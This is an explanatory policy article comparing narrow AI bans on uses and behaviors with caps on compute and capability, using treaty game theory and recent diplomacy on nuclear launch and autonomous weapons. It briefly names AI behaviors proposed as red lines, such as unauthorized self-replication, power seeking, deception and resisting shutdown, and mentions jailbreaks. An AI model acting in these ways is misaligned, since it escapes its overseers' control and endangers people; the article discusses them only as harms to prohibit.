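# Are narrow AI bans the ones states can afford? Prohibitions on uses and behaviors compared with caps on compute and capability

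## Bans on uses, behaviors, capabilities and compute

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a red line is a ban on a use or behavior that its supporters consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Two examples are a rule that no AI system may authorize a nuclear launch and a rule that no AI system may copy itself onto other computers without human permission. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments to write a short list of such bans into an international agreement. Other proposals are broader and would limit the computing power used to train a model, or what a finished model is able to do.

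A common argument for a short list of narrow bans is that governments can accept them because they would lose little income, while a limit on computing power or capability would hold back the whole industry. Whether that is right depends first on what each kind of rule forbids, which is less clear-cut in the proposals than their names suggest.

### Four kinds of restriction

Suppose governments worry that someone with little training could use an AI system to help design a more lethal virus. They could write four different rules to prevent this.

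A use-based ban restricts what people or states may do with an AI system, regardless of what the system can do. One such ban would make it an offense to design a weapon with AI's help. Use-based bans leave the model unchanged, and the authorities mostly learn of violations after they happen, if at all.

A behavior-based ban prohibits an AI system from ever doing certain things, even if someone asks, and requires the developer to ensure that it doesn't. The model must refuse the request about the virus, even when the user lies about his purpose or tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

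A capability cap prohibits building or releasing systems that can do a given thing or exceed a given test score. For example, a cap on virus design would bar a developer from releasing a model that tests show can design a virus, even if the model refuses such requests.

A compute cap limits the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would not name specific dangers such as viruses, but it assumes that models trained with more computation can do more, including dangerous things. The cap applies before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

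| Restriction | Example | Who has to obey | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based ban | No state may let an AI system authorize a nuclear launch | The user, whether a person, a company or an army | At the moment of use, with penalties after the harm |
| Behavior-based ban | An AI system must refuse to help design a biological weapon | The developer | In design and testing before release, then at every request |
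| Capability cap | Nobody may release a system that can copy itself to other computers unaided | The developer | Before release, or already during training in a strict version |
| Compute cap | Nobody may train a model with more than a fixed number of FLOP | The developer and whoever owns the data center | Before training |

Bans on uses and bans on behaviors often address the same danger. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance as an example. A use-based ban would stop a city from running AI surveillance in its public squares, even though the software could do it. A behavior-based ban would stop a household AI agent from tracking the neighbors, even when its owner tells it to for security.

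In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of a council on the future of AI wrote that bans on uses would typically work like other rules on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. Bans on behaviors, they wrote, would look more like the regulation of aircraft or reactors, where the developer has to meet design requirements in advance and also faces penalties if the system fails. A use-based ban therefore costs a law-abiding developer very little up front, while a behavior-based ban requires it to spend money before making any sales.

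### The Global Call and its two lists

The most prominent campaign for a list of prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil-society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it on September 22, 2025, around the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Their one demand is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with terms precise enough to apply and strong means of enforcement.

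More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed at the start, and the campaign later counted over 300 people and over 90 organizations. Among them are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some signatories work for companies that would have to comply, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their signatures are only weak evidence that insiders expect to be able to work under red lines, because the campaign does not commit signatories to any particular line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

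The organizers do offer examples in two groups, uses and behaviors. The bans on uses would forbid states to hand nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. They would also cover weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct), mass surveillance, systems that pass themselves off as human, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, hidden manipulation of minors, and the use of superhumanly persuasive systems on whole populations. The bans on behaviors would cover the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, assistance with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorized self-replication or self-improvement, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

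The organizers also claim that red lines are feasible. They call them "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. They cite precedents, including a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents on human control of nuclear weapons and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation, adopted by all 193 member states, against social scoring and mass surveillance. They also report that six workshops in five countries, with diplomats and researchers present, repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk. The workshops are limited evidence of feasibility, because participants had come to discuss red lines, and agreeing on risks is far from agreeing on a text that foreign ministries will sign.

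### Where a ban on behavior becomes a cap on capability

The Global Call lists self-replication as a behavior, but its wording would forbid companies to build or deploy systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without express human authorization. By the definitions above, that is a capability cap. A developer would be in breach as soon as it built a model that could copy itself, even if the model never did.

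Banning a capability can cost developers more than banning a behavior. A developer can comply with a rule that a model must not replicate without permission by using training, monitoring and locked-down servers, and can keep selling the model. If the rule instead banned models capable of replicating without permission, the developer would have to build models without the underlying skills, such as writing and running code, renting machines, moving files and fixing errors. Customers pay for those same skills when they buy a coding agent.

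The wording has a precedent in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), one of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Participants included Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement names five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The line on replication begins "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself", and the lines on cyberattacks and deception also use "able to". Only the line on power seeking plainly concerns conduct, since it forbids actions that unduly increase an AI system's own power. The organizers' account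 of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), confirms the stricter reading, describing the scientists as advocating a prohibition on developing systems that can do these things. It adds that senior Chinese officials heard the proposal on the second day and responded with enthusiasm.

The IDAIS signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Registration is much milder than a cap because it lets a government know about a large run without stopping it. The scientists evidently thought that a list of forbidden behaviors would need broader measures to support it.

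Other entries in the Global Call also depend on capability. The one on persuasion is listed among the uses, but it covers only systems that demonstrably outperform human experts, so a regulator would have to measure a capability before knowing whether the ban applied. As an example of red lines on behavior that companies already observe, the organizers cite OpenAI's policy of halting further development above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, but that halt is also triggered by a capability.

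People who want a rule that can be checked in advance tend to write it in terms of capability for a practical reason, not through careless drafting. An inspector can test whether a model is able to do something, but it is far harder to establish that the model will never do it, under any prompt from anyone.

Russell and his colleagues say a good behavioral red line has three properties. It is clear, so the forbidden behavior can be defined and measured. It is obviously unacceptable to cross, because doing so causes severe harm and offends widely shared norms. And it is universal, applying in every context, place and period. They concede that several of their nine examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination vary between legal systems. According to *AI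 governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, self-replication meets the criteria better because it consists of identifiable actions.

### The argument in three premises

With the kinds of rule apart, the argument from cost comes down to three claims:

1. States that accept narrow bans on uses or behaviors forgo little revenue.
2. States agree to what costs them little.
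3. What they agree to in this way is worth having, because it prevents a substantial share of the harm.

Forgone revenue here means the income that firms or a state would have earned from the banned activity. A ban can also make a state give up strategic value, meaning military or political advantage, and can impose compliance costs from testing, safeguards, refused customers and delayed releases. The claim about revenue could be true of a ban that sacrifices much strategic value and has high compliance costs.

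The Global Call comes closest to claiming that narrow bans are affordable when it describes red lines as the most practical step available "while allowing safe innovation to continue". This promises that the rest of the industry may carry on, without a cost estimate to support it. A figure elsewhere on the campaign's site suggests that the bans could be expensive. The organizers note that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to give up the limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in its $200 million contract with the US Department of War. They cite this as a sign that companies will keep to such limits. It also gives a rough indication, from a single customer, of how much money can depend on two of the uses on their list.

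The World Economic Forum group argues that a red line should be hard to comply with, so that it pushes safety engineering forward. It should require system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing, well beyond a filter on the model's answers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* goes further and puts the burden of proof on developers. It concludes that the makers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, probably could not show that their products will not cross a given line. One reason is that nobody can trace well enough why such a model produces what it does. Another is that a model that learned by imitating people may well reproduce the forbidden behavior. Developers who fail the test would have to redesign their systems. If governments applied that standard literally, a behavior-based ban would keep the current generation of models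 off the market and cost about as much as a cap. It is doubtful that many governments would be so strict, and the post gives its writers' opinion, with a disclaimer on the OECD's behalf. But a "behavior-based ban" can require either an output filter or a proof of safety, which are enormously different demands.

The Global Call's organizers attribute past treaties to the scale of the disaster that governments feared. Their examples include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have destroyed more than 72,000 metric tons of declared stockpiles. Both treaties cost the states that joined money. If the organizers are right, low cost is not what persuades states to agree, and governments that are frightened enough might also accept an expensive cap on compute or capability.

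The claim that narrow bans are worth having has the firmest support, though its supporters mean different things by it. The Global Call's organizers say that red lines exist to prevent the most severe and irreversible harms. The IDAIS scientists said that most of the risks from AI could be mitigated, but through technical research combined with a whole governance regime, including registration and access to global markets conditional on an international audit. The OECD-hosted post calls red lines an incomplete solution and a foundation for wider cooperation. A state could accept this weaker claim while thinking that the bans themselves prevent little.

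None of these documents contains all three premises. The full argument combines claims that different people make for different reasons, and the evidence can refute one of them without refuting the others.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, weeks before the Global Call's deadline, states had concluded no binding international agreement on AI red lines. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does bind its parties, but to general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. National and regional laws prohibit particular uses, most notably in the European Union. The Global Call's organizers had set a lower goal for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement by willing states to open treaty talks.

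Many governments have signed a different type of measure. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on September 21. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it calls for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and it invites UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. It is not binding and does not define those thresholds. The leaders of the United States and China were not among the 22 who first endorsed it. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger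 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quoted a softer request to begin discussions. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency,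 independent evaluation, and support for poorer countries, none of which is a prohibition. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

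Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, did ask for narrow bans the next day before the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, and he repeated his call for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

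## Why a ban that costs little is easier to agree

Whether a government agrees to a ban depends on the harm it expects the ban to prevent as well as on what it would have to give up. It may therefore refuse a ban that demands little but does nothing for the country, and accept one that demands a lot but might save it.

### What a government weighs

A state gains from joining a ban when

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > R + S + C$$

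Here $p_0$ is the probability of the harm without the ban, $p_1$ the probability with it, and $H$ the damage the harm would do to that state. The left side is the loss the state can expect to avoid. The right side adds up forgone revenue ($R$), strategic value ($S$) and compliance cost ($C$).

$H$ counts victims abroad only if the government chooses to care about them. It is also a guess, and governments' guesses can differ widely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the aims of such treaties and the conditions for ending them, assumes that states willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It bases this on a 2023 statement by leading figures in AI, which is weak evidence of what heads of government believe.

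In this example with invented numbers, a state faces a 1% chance of an AI disaster. A narrow ban cuts the risk to 0.9% and costs the state $100 million in lost revenue and compliance combined. A cap on compute cuts the risk to 0.2% and costs $500 billion.

| Measure | Harm to the state (H) | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cap | 1,000 | 8 | 500 | −492 |
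| Narrow ban | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Cap | 100,000 | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Narrow ban that also costs 2 in strategic value | 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 | −1.1 |

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the state joins the narrow ban and rejects the cap. People who call narrow bans affordable have something like this in mind. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, both measures are worth their cost, and the cap's net benefit is three times the narrow ban's. The cap breaks even at a harm of $62.5 trillion, and its net benefit exceeds the narrow ban's above about $71.4 trillion.

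The argument from cost therefore holds for governments that expect a moderate disaster but not for those that expect a civilizational one. By this logic, a campaigner who believes that AI could end civilization has no reason to prefer the narrow ban for its low cost, though he may settle for it because governments don't share his belief.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar reversal using game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each does best to pause, whatever the other does. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that the room for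 a moratorium looks limited at present.

In the last row of the table, the narrow ban takes away a military advantage worth 2, so the state refuses it even though it would lose almost no revenue. Weapons bans are the obvious candidates for this row, including the ban on autonomous weapons that the Geneva talks have not yet produced.

Strategic value also differs between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help enforce treaties, argues that a state has no reason to join a treaty if it is likely to win the race, values winning highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. The state that is behind could then offer concessions to make joining worthwhile. But the paper also finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better inside the treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of winning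 and the danger of catastrophe.

### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

The inequality treats $p_1$ as fixed, but $p_1$ depends on whether the other parties keep their word. Inside a country, a court can hold people to a contract. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) builds its analysis on the fact that no third party can do this for treaties. An international agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each state must find it in its own interest to join and then to comply, given what the others do. Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation is voluntary in two senses, because no state has to sign and nobody can reliably force a signatory to obey.

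Barrett wrote about fisheries, rivers and the atmosphere, where countries often face a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by polluting, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. Countries can face the same dilemma over bans on dangerous technology. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a public good that countries provide by refraining from something, and notes that many have strong incentives not to.

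The fear of cheating raises $p_1$, because a ban that rivals break in secret prevents less harm. Suppose one rival's cheating would cancel the whole benefit. With a harm of 100,000, the cap is worth its price of 500 only if the state thinks the rival is at least 62.5% likely to comply. The narrow ban, at a price of 0.1, is worth joining if the chance of compliance is above 0.1%. A state needs little trust in its partner to join the narrow ban, because it loses almost nothing if the partner cheats. This is a better reason to expect agreement on narrow bans than the revenue figures are.

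For some dangers, a single country that cheats or never joins is enough to cause the harm. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, calls these weakest-link problems, where the result depends on the states that contribute least. An AI system that copied itself out of one country's data centers could spread to all the others, so $p_1$ would depend on the most careless developer anywhere.

Verification can bring $p_1$ back down, but it has a cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. On its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2. Each country therefore gains 1.5 from a joint pause, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development spending, and will pay at most 1.5 for inspections. A 32% chance of exposing a secret program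 within twelve months is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught falls back to the race and its payoff of 1.0.

Gan also argues that this balance worsens over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start needs only 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors then have to find it sooner, which adds to the burden of inspection, and in Gan's example that burden exceeds the gain after month 18.9. Gan chose the values for national survival and control without evidence, so the exact date means little. The mechanism is more persuasive, and it applies far more to a cap than to a ban on a use that nobody finds profitable.

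Inspection can also make a state less secure. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the state that opens up. His own model leaves out this risk, which belongs in $S$ in the inequality. The risk can be as large for a narrow ban as for a broad one. Proving that no AI system has authority over nuclear weapons, for example, might mean showing a rival how the command system works.

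Where self-interest isn't enough, other parties can add rewards and penalties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, and WTO panels ruled against them. The rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus, timed to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists similar incentives for AI: a joint research laboratory, a share of the technology for states that are behind, and limits on trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate.

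### Who pays inside the country

A ban can be worth its cost to a country as a whole and still be rejected by its government. At a harm of 1,000, the narrow ban brings an expected benefit of $1 billion at a cost of $100 million. In a country of 100 million people, the benefit comes to $10 each. If two firms bear the whole cost, each stands to lose $50 million and has good reason to spend several million on lobbying, while few people will even write a letter for $10.

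Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, explain why political leaders prefer limited penalties in trade agreements. Leaders give in to an industry's demand for protection when they gain more from the industry than they lose from angry voters. Because they may need to give in again, they agree to penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to allow occasional ones. For the same reason, a government that signs an AI ban may still resist serious penalties for breaking it.

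The losses from a narrow ban can also fall mainly on a public body. A police force that would lose its cameras, or an army that would lose a weapon, has more access to ministers than most firms do, and can ask for an exemption while the ban goes ahead for everyone else. Compute caps have the same weakness, because their cost would fall first on a handful of developers and chip makers with far more at stake.

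### Easy to keep because it asks for little

States comply with most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars took this as evidence that cooperation seldom needs punishment, and that help, openness and discussion are enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only show that those treaties require little change. They compared these scholars to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at two districts' concerts, finds no difference, and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when her own district's orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

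The counting leaves out the depth of an agreement, which is how far states have to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%, and find that deeper cuts need harsher punishment to enforce. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both sides to a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

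Their historical cases make past treaties less encouraging. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The next, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Even the Montreal Protocol, which the Global Call's organizers offer as a precedent, looked shallow to them because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification. That may be too harsh on the protocol as it developed, since Barrett credits it with getting rich countries to pay for cuts in poor ones. The UN's framework convention on climate change is a clearer example of a shallow treaty. By 2008 almost every state had joined, and Barrett called compliance perfect, but the convention doesn't require any state to reduce emissions.

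A ban may be useless if every state gives up little by joining it. In the inequality, a state gives up little when it had no wish to do the forbidden thing. If that is true of every state, nobody was going to do it, so $p_0$ and $p_1$ are nearly equal and the ban prevents almost nothing. If some state does want to do it, that state gives up a lot by joining and is the most likely to stay out.

Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, but they argue that the success of these agreements is little evidence of what happens when an agreement requires more. Barrett has argued that states will often do better with a broad, shallow treaty than with a narrow, deep one. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems states don't have to choose between breadth and depth, provided that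 members may set their policies at different levels. Red lines can't easily use this approach, because their supporters want them to be universal.

### Three ways a cheap ban could still matter

The first reply is that rivals may need reassurance more than restraint. In a prisoners' dilemma, a state prefers to cheat even when the other side complies. But sometimes each side would hold back if it could be sure of the other, and goes ahead only because it fears the other will. If the state in the table loses its strategic value of 2 only when the rival cheats, and the harm is 1,000, the state gains from the narrow ban as long as the rival is more than 70% likely to comply. A treaty with modest inspections could provide that confidence. The treaty would be deep by the definition that Downs and colleagues use, since both sides would have gone ahead without it, and yet it would be easy to keep.

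*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer a mutual pause but fear being the only one to stop, so rational states would be unlikely to need much enforcement. Roussel and colleagues are more guarded. Their model produces this dilemma, but it also produces a situation, most common when the rivals are nearly level, in which both race even though they know the race will probably end badly. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other tries to overtake it. The trust-dilemma argument applies to a given ban only if both governments really fear having the forbidden thing themselves, as well as the other having it.

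A government may also sign in order to tie the hands of its successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, start from the standard model of environmental agreements, in which at most three countries join a deep treaty because the rest prefer to enjoy its benefits for free. They then let parties alternate in power, so that each government wants its successors to protect the environment more than they will. The possible number of members $m$ becomes

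$$m \le 2 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{1 - \beta^2}{(\epsilon/\gamma)^2}}$$

where $\beta$ is 1 if successive governments agree and falls as they diverge, and $\epsilon/\gamma$ is the damage a country's pollution does to each other country relative to the damage it does at home. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and the damage abroad is a tenth of that at home, eight countries can join. If the damage is the same everywhere, as with greenhouse gases, the limit is still three.

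Applied to AI, this argument supports bans on things a government might do to its own citizens, such as social scoring, much better than bans on AI help with making a virus that would cross every border. It also assumes that leaving the treaty is hard. Barrett describes how one Canadian government ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, without adopting the policies to meet its target, and a later one abandoned the target.

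National law can make such a promise harder to drop. Legislators can copy the text of an international ban into national law, which domestic police and courts then enforce. Downs and colleagues count this as real enforcement and cite the European Community, whose members let its law into their own legal systems as their cooperation deepened.

The rules on oil pollution at sea show how much compliance depends on what a law covers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The rule that replaced the limit required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. This cost shipowners more because it reduced their cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Port inspectors could see whether the tanks were there, and a ship without the right certificate could lose about $20,000 for each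 day in detention. The cheaper rule failed because nobody could check what a captain did at sea. A ban on a use of AI has the same problem, while a requirement that developers test a model before release is easier to check, as the ballast tanks were.

### What the argument predicts

If states decide mainly by lost revenue, they should agree first to ban uses that earn nobody money, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and be slower to ban products that companies already sell, such as surveillance systems. If strategic value matters more, the states with the strongest programs should be the most likely to refuse, even where no sales are at stake. When the losses from a ban fall mostly on one police force, army or industry, the text is likely to include exceptions for it.

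If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, the states that sign a ban will be those that had no plans to do what it prohibits, so signing won't change their conduct. A government shutting down a working program to comply would be evidence against them. The argument that low cost makes a ban easier to agree would be seriously weakened if the major powers refused one that took away no revenue or military advantage and cost almost nothing to comply with. If fear of disaster can outweigh cost, as it does in the example once the harm is large enough, governments should become more willing to accept costly limits after an incident that frightens them.

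## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The two military AI bans that governments have discussed most would cover automated nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control of nuclear launch in one sentence in 2024, while talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 without producing a rule. Lost revenue does not explain the difference, because technology companies would lose little from either ban. No firm sells a system that decides by itself to launch nuclear missiles, and a maker of armed drones could go on selling them with a human operator in charge.

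### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that military AI called for care and prudence, but made no specific commitments on it.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the warning systems that tell a president whether missiles are on the way and the software that proposes targets. A state could use AI in both and still comply, provided that a person gave the order. The sentence also doesn't define control. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would formally be in control, but might have little other information. The statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and covers only two of the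 nine nuclear-armed states.

The pledge changed almost nothing for the United States, because a 2022 review of American nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decision. China conceded slightly more, at least in words, because Xi first made the pledge in Lima, after American officials had publicly asked Beijing for one in May 2024.

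Neither country gave up much strategic value either. A machine's main advantage over a president is speed, which matters less to a country whose weapons would survive a first attack. Both countries keep some of their missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, so their leaders can wait before responding. A leader who lets a machine order a launch also gives up his most important power and risks a war he did not choose.

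A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders might see more value in automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, meant to order retaliation if a nuclear strike had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. If the Soviet government wanted a person involved even in that situation, the ban forbids something that few states want to do, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call it shallow. Its main use may be reassurance, since each side has some reason to fear what the other might automate, but a one-sentence ban without inspections provides only a little.

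### The understanding in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least on the surface, when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He called AI "SI", for super intelligence, as the Trump administration does.

He described the understanding in several ways that differ widely in scope. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, that would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approves an offensive satisfies this last version, even if every drone in the offensive then picks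 its own targets.

According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to show which version the presidents meant. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's army wants AI precisely to decide faster than its adversaries.

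Bessent presented the understanding as one that would not hold the United States back. He said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the country had to stay ahead. Trump made the argument from cost when he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation of AI but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The rule he and Xi agreed on met this condition, but it is so loose that it is hard to name a weapon or a plan that either country must now abandon. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, and nothing Bessent said suggests that those plans will change.

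### A pledge that most governments declined

Governments have also tried to agree on principles for military AI in general, through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

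The declaration was not binding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Signatories were to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception broad enough for any defense ministry to use to withhold information. If asking little of states were enough to win their support, nearly all of them should have signed.

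Some delegates blamed the low count on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made governments wary of any joint document. That explanation has little to do with what the principles ask of states, so the low count is weaker evidence that governments found them too demanding. But Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" with their adversaries. He cited how fast Russia and China were moving as a reason both to develop military AI quickly and to keep working on its responsible use.

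### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The demand for a binding rule on autonomous weapons is older. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, raised the subject in 2013 because he feared such weapons might automatically attack civilians, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled in an interview with Goldberg. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, and states that wanted to ban cluster munitions wrote their own treaty outside it in 2008.

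Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces what happened to the text after that. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but press reports agree with him about the result and Russia's part in it.

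Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put brackets around its main provisions and proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". A new draft on Friday proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through the night, and by about two on Saturday morning the draft no longer included a commitment to a binding result. Under that draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may or may not be binding, and any party can still veto it.

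Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The United States was still far from the majority's position. It prefers to leave controls to each state under existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and Human Rights Watch criticized its proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Britain, all of which develop AI weapons, wanted a non-binding agreement. Reports conflict on France and Germany. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 states that asked for a negotiating mandate, while RBC-Ukraine, also relaying the Guardian, puts them among the opponents of binding law. They may have wanted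 negotiations but not binding law.

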